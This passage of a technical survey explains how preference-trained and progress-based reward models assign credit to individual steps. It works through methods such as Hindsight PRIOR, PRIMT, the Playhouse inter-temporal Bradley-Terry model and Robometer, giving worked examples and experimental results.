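The same paper avoids the D4RL datasets because earlier research found that agents can get high returns on them even with incorrect rewards, so good locomotion scores are weaker evidence of good credit assignment. In the PAWS experiments, Taranovic and colleagues found that Preference Transformer was about three percentage points ahead of a step-by-step baseline on Meta-World with 500 comparisons, so the large advantage in AntMaze evidently does not carry over to every task.

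None of these scores tests whether the weights identify the steps that caused the judges' verdicts. A game team could test this with the edited trajectories described earlier, by changing a heavily weighted step and asking judges to compare the clips again. If the weights are right, these changes should reverse more verdicts than changes to lightly weighted steps. An easier first check is to train the model several times from different random starts. If the large weights fall on different steps each time, they can't all be identifying the same cause.

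## Using outside information to find the steps that mattered

Preference Transformer learns its weights from the comparisons alone. Other methods look for the important steps using information that the comparisons don't contain, such as a model of how the environment behaves, a recording of an expert, or the general knowledge of a large pretrained model.

### Spreading a known return over earlier steps

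The idea comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where some games give a reward long after the actions that led to it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) trained an LSTM to predict an episode's final return after every step, and set each step's reward to the change in that prediction.

Suppose an agent gets 1 point at the end of an episode if it has gone through a door. The predicted final score starts at 0, rises to 0.3 after the agent walks towards the switch, falls to 0.2 when it bumps into a wall, rises to 0.9 when it presses the switch, and reaches 1 when it walks through the door. Each step's reward is the change in prediction, so the four steps get 0.3, −0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The bump gets a negative reward even though the episode succeeded.

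If the last prediction differs from the true return, the method adds the difference at the end of the episode. Every episode therefore keeps its original total and the best policy stays the same, so a bad division of the return mainly slows learning. Across 52 Atari games, redistribution led to a higher final score in 29 and a lower one in 23. The gains were clearest in games with long delays, such as *Bowling*, where it moved reward from the end of the episode to the actions that steer the ball. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that the method can create spurious rewards and that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences.

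The simplest method described in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) gives every step an equal share of the return. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) redistributes reward using demonstrations, and ten of them were enough for an agent to learn to mine a diamond in Minecraft. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) use a language model to identify which earlier events explain a reward, then move the reward to those events. They tested this in the survival game Crafter, with the reward for all technology achievements given at the end. When episodes could last 1,000 steps, their agent scored about twice as much as one trained with an earlier language-model method, but with a limit of 150 steps, the two scores were close.

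Preference training doesn't provide a return, so the reward model has to estimate one and divide it among the steps. The best policy is not guaranteed to stay the same after this division.

### Hindsight PRIOR

In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) adapt return redistribution to comparisons. They assume that people judge a segment by the few steps that summarise it, and that these are the steps that best predict what happens next. To find these steps, they train a transformer as a world model that predicts the next state from the steps so far, using the agent's own experience and no labels. Once a segment is complete, the world model predicts the state that follows it, and the attention on each earlier step serves as that step's importance $\alpha_t$. These scores add up to 1 over the segment.

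The reward model is an ordinary one that scores each step separately. For a segment of $H$ steps with predicted return $\hat G = \sum_t \hat r_t$, training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second pulls each step's reward towards a target, which is the step's importance times the predicted return. In the clip with the door switch, suppose the reward model starts with even credit and the world model attends mostly to the press:

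| Step | Importance | Current reward | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk towards the switch | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Walk towards the switch | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Press the switch | 0.50 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Stand by the opening door | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Stand by the opening door | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The targets have the same total as the current rewards, so the extra loss can move credit to the press without changing the predicted preference. The agent also receives these step rewards directly, so the method avoids a problem with Preference Transformer, which trains the agent on rewards without their weights.

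### How Hindsight PRIOR performed

Verma and Metcalf tested the method on six Meta-World tasks and on three DeepMind Control tasks, in which simulated bodies walk or run. A script compared 50-step segments by their true reward. They allowed between 400 and 10,000 comparisons for a Meta-World task, and 100 or 1,000 for a DeepMind Control task. The main baseline was PEBBLE, which uses the same training procedure without the extra loss. The other three baselines extend PEBBLE.

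The scores below compare each agent with one trained on the true reward, which would score 1. They are averaged over all of training, so an agent that learns quickly scores higher than one that reaches the same level later.

| Task | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | Best of the three extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Open a door | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Open a drawer | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
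| Sweep an object into a hole | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Press a button | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Unlock a door | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Walker, walking | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Quadruped, walking | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Hindsight PRIOR scored highest on seven of the nine tasks, though its lead was small on some. On the window task, its success rate eventually reached 100 per cent, while the baselines levelled off at about 80 per cent.

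Several ablations tested where the improvement came from. When every step had equal importance, the agent did about as well as with PEBBLE or slightly better, which is unsurprising because preference training spreads credit evenly by default. A different way of teaching the reward model about the environment's dynamics helped, but less than the importance scores did. Exaggerating the differences in importance had no further effect.

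When the extra loss dominated training, the agent learned nothing, because a reward of zero at every step makes the return and the targets zero, which satisfies that loss perfectly. The comparisons have to establish the total return, since the importance scores only divide it among the steps.

In another test on the window task, the script gave the wrong answer for 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the comparisons. Hindsight PRIOR did better than PEBBLE at every error rate, and with 20 per cent wrong labels it still beat PEBBLE with no wrong labels. This is probably because the world model never uses the labels, so wrong ones don't directly affect the importance scores, though they still affect the return that those scores divide. The errors were random, whereas a person who misunderstands a task may make the same error every time.

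### Mistakes inside good segments

An importance score is never negative, so every target in a segment has the same sign as the predicted return. Suppose the agent bumps into a wall on its way to the switch, and the reward model has already learned that bumping is bad. The bump changes where the agent goes next, so the world model gives it a high importance:

| Step | Importance | Current reward | Target |
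|---|---|---|---|
| Walk towards the switch | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Bump into the wall | 0.3 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Press the switch | 0.4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Stand by the opening door | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Stand by the opening door | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The extra loss pulls the reward for bumping from −1 towards 0.6, a higher target than the one for walking. RUDDER does not have this problem, because its predictions can fall as well as rise. Hindsight PRIOR can still learn that the bump is bad if other comparisons show it, but the extra loss works against those comparisons.

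The problem is worse because the comparisons don't determine what constant is added to every reward. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the table changes the predicted return to −3, and the target for pressing the switch becomes −1.2, the lowest in the segment. The extra loss can therefore favour or penalise the decisive step depending on this constant. The DeepMind Control tasks are unlikely to expose this weakness because their true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it could matter much more in a game where judges penalise damage or wasted ammunition.

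### Weighting steps by their similarity to an expert's

Search-based preference weighting relies on an expert's recorded actions instead of a world model. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Gao, Shi and colleagues, sets out the procedure. For each step in a compared segment, the algorithm finds the most similar state-action pair in the demonstrations and measures the distance $d_t$ to it. It then turns the distances into weights that add up to 1:

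$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{H}\exp(-d_k/\tau)}$$

The preference loss uses a weighted sum of rewards instead of a plain sum, as in Preference Transformer. The temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly the weights favour expert-like steps. With $\tau = 0.7$, four steps at distances of 0, 0.7, 1.4 and 1.4 get weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. As $\tau$ increases, all four weights approach 0.25.

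Gao and colleagues tested the method on the eight Meta-World tasks where Preference Transformer fell behind a Markovian model on average, with scripted comparisons and a single demonstration per task. These are the average success rates:

| Method | Uses the demonstration | 100 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian reward model | No | 45% | 42% |
| LiRE, which learns from ranked lists | No | 54% | 56% |
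| D-REX, which adds pairs that favour the demonstration | Yes | 47% | 45% |
| Search-based preference weighting | Yes | 62% | 69% |

The comparison with D-REX is fairer, since both methods had the demonstration. The box-closing task shows how preference comparisons and the demonstration complement each other. With 100 comparisons and no demonstration, the Markovian model succeeded 2 per cent of the time. Cloning the demonstration alone succeeded 18 per cent of the time, and search-based weighting, which uses both, succeeded 47 per cent of the time. Results often varied by 10 to 15 percentage points between training runs.

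Gao and colleagues also used their weights in the extra loss from Hindsight PRIOR. Over three tasks with 200 comparisons, this variant averaged a 36 per cent success rate, compared with 61 per cent for the weighted sum and 32 per cent for the Markovian model. They suspect the extra loss conflicts with the preference loss. The bump example shows one way this can happen. But the test doesn't evaluate Hindsight PRIOR itself, because the weights came from a demonstration instead of a world model.

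With 200 comparisons from experienced human annotators, the method succeeded 56 per cent of the time at closing the box and 70 per cent at sweeping an object into a hole. Preference Transformer succeeded 19 and 39 per cent of the time. The result is encouraging, but Preference Transformer had no demonstration to learn from, and the test did not include the Markovian model.

The evidence that the right steps get the credit is weaker. On one task, the distribution of learned rewards was much closer to the true distribution than the Markovian model's was, but a reward model could match that distribution and still give the high rewards to the wrong steps. Plots of individual clips are more direct evidence, and they show the learned rewards following the true ones closely, but there are only a few of them.

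When a segment loses, training lowers each step's reward in proportion to its weight, so the most expert-like steps lose the most reward. If a robot approaches a box exactly as the expert did and then drops the lid, the drop may get a low weight because it is unlike anything in the demonstration. The approach would then lose several times as much reward as the drop. Winning segments that contain the same approach can offset this loss, but they do little to establish that dropping the lid is bad.

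### Editing single steps with a language model

*PRIMT*, by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, replaces the human judge with foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data). In the main experiments, GPT-4o judges each pair of trajectories twice, once from a list of positions and actions and once from selected video frames. Weighted rules then combine the two judgements.

The method also uses the language model to create new comparisons. Before training, the model writes programs that produce 200 varied attempts at the task, so that early comparisons don't consist only of random flailing. During training, it works backwards from clear preferences:

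1. It picks out the steps that it considers responsible for the preferred segment's win.
2. It changes one of these steps slightly to make the segment worse, for example by adding a short hesitation before the robot grasps a cube.
3. It compares the edited segment with the original, and the method keeps the pair only if the original still wins.

The rest of the segment stays the same, apart from some smoothing around the edit, so the pair isolates the effect of one step, which pairs of ordinary recordings rarely do.

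An extra loss uses the edited pairs. Write $\hat r_t$ for a step's reward in the original segment and $\hat r'_t$ for its reward in the edited one:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{edit}} = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{edited}} \log\big(1+e^{\hat r'_t-\hat r_t}\big) + \sum_{t\,\notin\,\text{edited}} \big(\hat r_t-\hat r'_t\big)^2$$

The first sum pushes the reward of the original step above that of the edited one. The second keeps the rewards of the other steps equal. Unlike the targets in Hindsight PRIOR, this loss can lower the reward for a mistake, but only if the language model generates that mistake in an edited step.

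Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, with 100-step segments and up to 20,000 judgements per task. It outperformed other methods that use foundation models as judges. It was competitive with an agent trained on labels scripted from the true reward, and outperformed that agent on two tasks. Since the scripted labels were correct by definition, the trajectories the method created probably account for much of its advantage on those two tasks.

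The ablations covered two tasks, opening a door and picking up an object. The agent learned more slowly at first without the programs' initial attempts, but ended at a similar level. Its final performance dropped considerably without the edited segments, and also dropped when the reward model trained on those segments as ordinary comparisons, without the extra loss.

That last result is hard to interpret because the extra loss could help in two ways. A reward model that scores steps separately gives identical steps identical rewards, so the second sum is zero wherever the segments match. If only one step differs, the first sum is exactly the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for that pair, and the extra loss can help only by giving edited pairs more weight in training. When an edit covers several steps, the extra loss also requires each edited step to score lower, not just their total. An ablation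 that only gave the edited pairs more weight would show which effect matters.

### When each assumption fails

No experiment has compared the three methods directly. The PRIMT and Hindsight PRIOR tests had three Meta-World tasks in common, but the PRIMT tests did not include Hindsight PRIOR. For a new game, the choice of method depends mostly on which method's assumption about the important steps is plausible.

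Hindsight PRIOR assumes that the steps that predict the future are the ones that matter to the judge. In an imagined stealth game, an agent shoots a bystander from a distance and walks on. Nothing later in the clip depends on the shot, so the world model can predict the rest without it, but a judge may reject the clip because of the shot alone. Stepping into a lift, by contrast, changes everything the agent encounters next, but the judge may not care about it. Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that the steps important to the world model's predictions may not matter to a given person.

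Search-based weighting relies on the decisive steps resembling the expert's. If the demonstration reaches an exit by the stairs, an agent might find that it can get there in half the time by jumping over a railing. Judges prefer the trajectory with the jump, but the jump is the step least like the demonstration, so most of the credit goes to the ordinary walking before it. More demonstrations would help if one of them included the jump. One demonstration is probably enough more often for robot-arm tasks than for games with many good strategies.

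PRIMT relies on a foundation model to identify what matters, but Wang and colleagues document a case in which this failed. In one clip of the door task, the robot gripped the handle correctly. In another, its gripper touched the hinge side of the door. The language model, which receives only positions and actions, rated the clips as equal, while the model that receives video frames detected the error. PRIMT uses only the language model to check edited segments. If an edit moved the gripper from the handle to the hinge side, the check could discard the edit as no worse than the original, and the reward model would not be trained on a comparison that isolates the grip.

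## Rewards built from judged moments of progress

Hindsight PRIOR, search-based weighting and PRIMT all try to infer which steps a judge cared about. A more direct method is to ask the judge, who can point to the moments in an episode when the agent picked up the right object or dropped it. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind collected millions of such marks and trained an agent on them.

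### Marking moments within one episode

The agent acts in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house. One player, the setter, chooses what to ask for and gives instructions or asks questions in everyday language. Another, the solver, carries out the instructions or answers the questions. Each episode lasts five minutes.

Two such episodes are hard to compare because their instructions, rooms and conversations differ. The setter might ask for a row of yellow fruit in one and the colour of the bed in the other. A preference for one episode may therefore reflect the tasks more than the agent's skill. Cutting the episodes into short segments would not help, because the instructions would still differ. Abramson and colleagues considered starting both episodes from the same room and instruction, but robots are hard to reset in this way, and long interactions diverge even from the same start.

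Raters therefore judged moments within a single episode. A rater scrolls back and forth through the recording, sees what the solver saw, and clicks on moments of progress or regression. For the instruction to put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom, the positive moments under the guidelines are picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. Picking up something else or wandering into another room is negative.

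Raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 30,000 hours of play. They averaged about 14 marks per episode, or one every 21 seconds. Most episodes had only one rater. Some episodes showed human solvers. In others, a second person took control whenever the agent failed, so those recordings included mistakes followed by their corrections.

### From marks to a utility

The reward model learns a utility $U(x_{\le t})$, a single number for everything the solver has seen and heard up to step $t$. It includes an LSTM, so the same view can have different utilities depending on what happened earlier.

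Abramson and colleagues call their training method the inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model, because it compares two times in one episode instead of two clips. For every pair of times $t_1 < t_2$, the algorithm computes the utilities $U_1$ and $U_2$ and looks at the marks in between:

| Marks between the two times | Loss | Effect on the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | $-\log\sigma(U_2-U_1)$ | Rises |
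| Only negative | $-\log\sigma(U_1-U_2)$ | Falls |
| None | $C\,(U_2-U_1)^2$ | Stays level |
| Both kinds | None | The algorithm skips the pair |

The constant $C$ sets how strongly the model holds utility steady when nothing noteworthy happens. This helps with credit assignment because a positive mark with unmarked stretches on either side places the rise in utility close to the mark, whereas a comparison of two clips does not show how to divide credit among their steps.

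The marks don't determine how large each rise should be. An interval with three positive marks has the same loss as an interval with one, and a rater can't show that placing the duck matters more than entering the bedroom. As with clips, the sizes depend partly on the network, but here they also depend on the penalty for unmarked intervals.

### The reward is the change in utility

The reward for a step is the change in utility that it brings:

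$$r_t = U(x_{\le t+1}) - U(x_{\le t})$$

Here is an invented episode with the duck, in which the utility changes only at the marked moments:

| Event | Mark | Utility afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | |
| Picks up the duck | + | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drops it | − | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Picks it up again | + | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Enters the bedroom | + | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Puts the duck on the shelf | + | 3.0 | 1.2 |
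| Total | | | 3.0 |

The rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial one, because every utility in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(U_{t+1}-U_t\big) = U_T - U_0$$

Rewarding changes in utility removes two problems that affect reward models trained on clips. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the rewards unchanged, so an arbitrary constant can't encourage the agent to prolong or shorten an episode. An agent that stands by an open door also earns nothing for it, because its utility stays the same.

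Repetition is harmless only if the utility returns to its earlier value. In the table, dropping the duck and picking it up again gains nothing because the pick-up only restores the 0.8 lost in the drop. If raters marked every pick-up but overlooked the drops, a utility that depends on history could rise each time, and the agent would have an incentive to keep dropping the duck and picking it up.

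### What discounting changes

The Playhouse agent discounts later rewards with $\gamma = 0.96$, which halves their weight every 17 steps. The intermediate utilities then no longer cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(U_{t+1}-U_t\big) = -U_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}U_t + \gamma^{T-1}U_T$$

The middle term gives the agent a small reward for its utility at every step. In a 100-step episode, the final utility keeps less than 2 per cent of its weight. The term is partly useful because it teaches the agent to avoid drops. If the agent takes ten steps to pick the duck up again, the drop and recovery together now reduce its return by about 0.27.

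But discounting can also give a necessary setback a negative return. Suppose a robot has pushed a plug halfway into a socket at the wrong angle, which gives it a utility of 0.8. It has to pull the plug out, which lowers the utility to 0.5, before it can insert it fully and reach 1. The return from this detour is $-0.3 + 0.5\gamma^k$ if the insertion comes $k$ steps after the withdrawal. Without discounting, the return is 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.96$, it is negative if $k$ is 13 or more, so the robot gets a higher return by leaving the plug where it is.

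Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, derive this problem for robots and correct it with potential shaping. They multiply the new progress estimate $\Phi$ by the discount factor and add a separate reward for finishing the task:

$$r_t = r_{\text{success}} + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

The discounted shaping terms now add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ over an endless episode, whatever the robot does. The success reward alone therefore determines which behaviour is best, and the detour with the plug is worthwhile however long it takes. When $\gamma = 0.96$, waiting in a state where $\Phi = 0.8$ gives the robot a shaping reward of $-0.032$ per step, whereas plain differences in $\Phi$ would give zero.

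When Tan and colleagues removed this correction, average success on three real-robot tasks fell from 85.0 to 41.3 per cent, and the robot tended to settle in good-enough states. With the correction, their system succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time on eight real tasks, compared with 68.0 per cent for a system rewarded only for success. This second comparison isolates the effect of the reward less well because the two systems also used different learning algorithms. On ten simulated tasks, the lead was only about one percentage point.

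### Training and testing the Playhouse agent

The Playhouse agent had no separate success reward, and its rewards were plain differences. It started as a behavioural clone of human solvers and kept training on their recordings during reinforcement learning, which probably limited how much it learned to wait.

Because live practice with people would have been too slow, Abramson and colleagues restored the starting layout of a recorded episode and replayed the setter's instructions at their original times while the agent acted freely. A replayed setter can't answer a clarifying question or wait for a slow agent. The team also tried using another network trained to play the setter. Agents trained with this network did as well in live tests as those trained with replayed instructions, but worse on difficult instructions.

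In the live tests, people gave the agent an average of 3.5 instructions per five-minute episode and judged whether it had succeeded. It succeeded 89 per cent of the time, more than nine-tenths of the human rate and significantly better than the agent trained by cloning alone. It also finished sooner. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, it succeeded about twice as often as the cloning agent, which had stopped improving.

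Another test used 162 situations from episodes in which people had tried to challenge the agent. Each agent continued every situation ten times, and people judged the results. The agent trained on marks beat a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters. Agents trained on the exact rewards of six scripted tasks did well on those tasks but poorly on this test, so accurate rewards for a few narrow tasks could not replace human judgements of varied ones. Training on marks improved movement more than question answering.

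The team also tested whether a second round of marking would help, using a large number of episodes for a single task. In the first round, people asked the cloned agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, raters marked the episodes, and a new agent trained on the resulting reward. That agent then played 66,000 more episodes, which raters marked for the second round. Each round produced a better agent, and the second-round agent scored above human players on the tower test.

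The experiments offer some evidence for using utilities. When a model predicted the marks and the agent received +1 or −1 for each predicted mark, the agent improved on cloning but did significantly worse than with utility differences. The experiments don't show that marks work better than comparisons of clips, since no Playhouse agent trained on such comparisons.

### When the agent has to undo its work

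Abramson and colleagues warn that their method may make the agent short-sighted, because raters find local progress easiest to judge. The agent may avoid an action that raters often mark as a regression, even when that action is the only way to reach the goal.

Suppose someone asks for a tower with a yellow block at the bottom, but the agent has already put a blue block on a green one and has to take both down. A rater may mark each removal as negative, then mark each placement of the yellow, green and blue blocks as positive. The algorithm skips the most useful comparison, between the wrong tower and the finished one, because the interval between them contains both negative and positive marks.

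Whether rebuilding increases total reward then depends on reward sizes that the marks don't specify. If each removal gets −1.0 and each placement gets +0.8, rebuilding gains 0.4. If each removal gets −1.5 instead, rebuilding loses 0.6, and the agent should leave the wrong tower standing. Both sets of numbers are consistent with every mark, and discounting makes rebuilding less favorable in either case.

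Abramson and colleagues suggest collecting judgements over longer interactions, though this would make rewards scarcer. A smaller change would be to ask raters to compare the moments before and after a mixed interval. A rater who understands why the blocks have to come down could also mark their removal as progress, but the rater would need to see the agent's plan.

### Progress scores from video

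Robot researchers have since adopted the idea of scoring every moment, mostly without human labels. The simplest progress score is the fraction of a successful demonstration that has elapsed. Frame $t$ of $T$ gets a score of $t/T$, so frame 40 of 100 gets 0.4. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict these scores from video and a written instruction.

A reward model trained only on successes tends to score failures too highly. *ReWiND* therefore plays some demonstrations forwards and then backwards, with progress labels that rise and then fall. In reverse, a video of a robot grasping a cup looks much like a robot dropping it. In simulation, policies trained with these rewards succeeded at new tasks about twice as often as those trained with rival methods. On a real two-armed robot, the rewards led to a fivefold improvement over the pretrained policy.

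*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot and from people. Successful demonstrations supply progress labels for each frame. Failed attempts usually have no such labels, since nobody knows how much progress they made, so they serve as the losing side in comparisons with successes. The model also learns from rewound videos and from videos paired with the wrong instruction, for which it should predict zero progress throughout.

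Liang and colleagues tested how well the model's final scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in unfamiliar scenes. Progress labels alone gave a rank correlation of about 0.3. Adding comparisons raised it to about 0.5, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64. Failures also helped in *DenseReward* (2026), where leaving them out of training increased the model's average error from 0.081 to 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1.

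With Robometer's rewards, a real robot's success rate at moving a bowl rose from 20 to 85 per cent in about 45 minutes of practice. On a two-stage task, its success rate rose from 20 to 70 per cent, while another reward model brought no improvement. That model often gave full reward when the robot handled the wrong object or dropped corn beside a pot.

At each step, these agents receive the progress score itself as the reward, not the change in the score. With *ReWiND*, a robot that waits at a score of 0.8 receives 0.8 per step, so the bonus for success has to outweigh the reward for waiting. In the bowl task, Liang and colleagues subtracted 1 from the reward at every step before success, so a robot waiting at 0.8 would lose 0.2 per step until it finished.

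Necessary detours are still difficult to score. When the instruction was just to make coffee, Robometer's score stalled or fell during parts of a successful attempt, but it rose steadily when the instruction listed the steps. This is a single example, but it suggests that a progress model can score an apparent step back as progress if the instruction includes the plan.

### Marks for setbacks and recoveries

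*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) marks the moments within one execution where progress stalls or reverses and where the robot recovers. A language model and human annotators labelled these events independently, and reviewers settled disagreements. On a subset of 8,146 trajectories, the model and the annotators agreed on the main type of event 88 per cent of the time.

If a robot drops a cup and then picks it up again, the loss for a frame $t$ after the drop is

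$$\ell(t) = \max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(p_{\text{before}}, p_{\text{recovered}}) + m\big)^2$$

where $p$ is the predicted progress and $m$ is a margin. Suppose the model predicts 0.60 before the drop, 0.50 with the cup on the table and 0.55 after the recovery. With a margin of 0.1, the loss is $0.05^2$, and it pushes the middle score down until it reaches 0.45. Nobody has to say how much progress the drop destroyed. Clock labels from clean demonstrations fix the overall scale, and the robot's reward uses the same corrected difference as *Robo-Dopamine*.

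An experiment on four simulated tasks separates the effect of the marks from that of ordinary comparisons. Every reward model started from the same network and used the same clock labels:

| Added to the clock labels | Average success over the course of training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.6% |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories | 19.4% |
| Marked setbacks and recoveries | 36.7% |

The comparisons and the marks covered the same additional trajectories, so this is good evidence that knowing where a setback occurred helped more than an overall verdict. But with marks and no further clock labels, the model's scores varied by only 0.002 within a trajectory, far too little to guide a robot. Even with both kinds of label, the model got only 54 per cent of the marked relations right in unseen trajectories with unrecovered setbacks, up from 42 per cent with clock labels alone.

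Nie and colleagues then compared complete systems, giving them all the same practice time in each setting. LIBERO is a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| Success rate | Reward for success only | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 LIBERO tasks | 44% | 48% | 63% |
| 3 insertion tasks, real robot | 23% | 38% | 60% |
| 3 other handling tasks, real robot | 67% | 82% | 90% |

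Robometer was adapted to each task with the same trajectories, but it did worse than the plain success reward on two of the four groups of LIBERO tasks. So using a progress model that misjudges setbacks can be worse than using no progress model. For each real task, people needed only about a minute to mark events in five flawed attempts, though the model had already been trained on a much larger marked dataset.

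### Frame order as a reward in games

In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) apply progress scoring to two Game Boy games, the puzzle game *Catrap* and a *Kirby* game. They take frames from expert videos, shuffle all but the first, and train a vision-language model to put the shuffled frames in order. Shuffling stops the model from simply scoring later frames higher.

Every 15 steps while the agent plays, the model tries to put the agent's latest 15 frames in chronological order. The reward is the rank correlation between the model's order and the true one. With four frames, for example, the reward is 1 if the model orders them correctly, 0.6 if it swaps the first with the second and the third with the fourth, and −1 if it reverses them all, as it might when the agent undoes its work. The agent receives no reward from the game.

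| Success rate | Reward for finishing only | Frame-order reward |
|---|---|---|
| *Catrap*, level 2 | 50% | 100% |
| *Catrap*, level 4 | 7% | 72% |
| *Catrap*, level 6 | 20% | 32% |
| *Kirby*, first level | 40% | 7% |

Levels 4 and 6 require the player to back out of dead ends, so the reward does not rule out necessary detours. But results on those levels varied widely across the five training runs, and on *Kirby*, the longer task, a plain reward for finishing worked much better.

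It is also unclear how much of the model's signal is specific to *Catrap*. A version trained on videos of simulated robot arms did at least as well as the main version, reaching 87 per cent on level 4 and 53 per cent on level 6. Part of the signal may come from general visual cues about the direction of time.

The correlation doesn't depend on how much progress the agent makes, so 15 frames of slight but orderly progress earn as much as 15 frames that nearly finish the level. Unlike changes in utility, its rewards also don't cancel out when the agent returns to where it started. Maksyuta and colleagues tested this with recordings that run forwards and backwards with no net progress. The total reward kept growing with very short windows and stayed near zero with very long ones, so the window has to suit the game.

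## Comparing subgoals and skills instead of single actions

Credit assignment is hard in long tasks partly because the credit must be divided among thousands of actions. A hierarchy reduces the number of decisions that need credit. A high-level policy occasionally chooses a subgoal (a state to reach, or an instruction such as "pick up the mug") or a skill (a short learned pattern of actions), and a low-level policy produces the actions that carry out the choice. Preferences can then apply to the high-level choices alone.

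### Twenty choices instead of 3,000 steps

A high-level policy that picks a new subgoal every 150 steps makes 20 choices in a five-minute task of 3,000 steps. In the earlier button-pressing example, with $T$ decisions per episode, the signal matched the noise after $2T-1$ episodes. Reducing $T$ from 3,000 to 20 therefore lowers the requirement from 5,999 episodes to 39.

The 150 steps within each subgoal still need credit, which a single judgment of the whole episode doesn't provide. Checking whether the agent reached each subgoal can provide it. By the same formula, 150 steps need 299 scored attempts. Each episode contains 20 attempts, so 15 episodes are enough if a single low-level policy handles every subgoal. This saving depends on the subgoal checks, because without them there is still no way to assign credit to the steps within each subgoal.

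Recorded behaviour can also be used to assign credit to the actions within a skill. In *Skill Preferences*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a network to turn ten-action stretches of recorded behaviour into skills for a simulated kitchen robot. Half the recordings were random movement, so a simulated teacher labelled 120 trajectories as structured or noisy, and the network learned mainly from structured behaviour. A script then compared sequences of five skills by how much closer they brought the robot to finishing its task. Each sequence covered 50 actions, but the reward model added up only five scores, one for each skill.

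With 300 to 1,000 comparisons, the robot solved most of the six tasks. An agent that learned from comparisons of single actions did worse on all six, but it also had no skills to explore with, so credit assignment alone doesn't explain the gap.

### EPO on household tasks

*EPO* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applies preferences at both levels of an agent for ALFRED, a simulator of household tasks. One language model turns an instruction into subgoals with a fixed form, such as "Moveto desk" and "Pickup statue". A second takes one subgoal at a time and chooses from 12 types of low-level action until it predicts the subgoal is complete.

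No person compares anything. The preference data come from the environment in three stages:

1. A reward model trains on annotated tasks. It receives the instruction, a proposed subgoal or action, and a text description of the environment's feedback, which covers the objects in view and whether attempted interactions worked. Correct proposals get a high reward and randomly chosen wrong ones a low reward.
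2. On tasks without annotations, the reward model ranks the agent's own proposals, and a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked proposal form a pair.
3. Each language model trains on these pairs with DPO, plus a term that makes it imitate the preferred proposal.

Each pair contains two options for the same decision, so there is no trajectory-level preference to divide among steps. But the reward model has to score a subgoal without information about how the task turns out. This works when the error is immediately visible, as when an instruction mentions a cup and the room contains only a mug. It works less well when a plan looks sensible but fails ten minutes later.

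The agent completed 62 per cent of test tasks in unfamiliar rooms, against 50 per cent for the best earlier method. The ablations, also in unfamiliar rooms, show where the success came from:

| Addition | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback as input to the subgoal model | 44.0% | 53.3% |
| Feedback as input to the action model | 29.1% | 51.2% |
| Preference training for the action model | 51.2% | 55.4% |
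| Preference training, 10% of the data annotated | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| Preference training, all of the data annotated | 53.8% | 54.8% |

Giving the models information about what was in the room and whether their actions had worked helped far more than preference training, which added between one and four points and was most useful when annotations were scarce. Low-level actions are also unusually easy in ALFRED. A hard-coded program reached 53.8 per cent in place of the action model, but such a program should not be expected to do as well at steering a character through a fight.

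### Subgoals for a robot arm

For continuous control, *PIPER* (Singh, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) trains a high-level policy whose subgoals are target positions. The low-level policy loses a point for every step it spends away from the target, so a distance check assigns credit to the actions within each subgoal. In the maze task, an episode lasts 225 steps and the high-level policy chooses a new subgoal every 15 steps, which gives 15 choices. Picking up a block takes 50 steps and about seven choices. The other tasks are pushing a block, fitting a hollow block over a post and opening a microwave.

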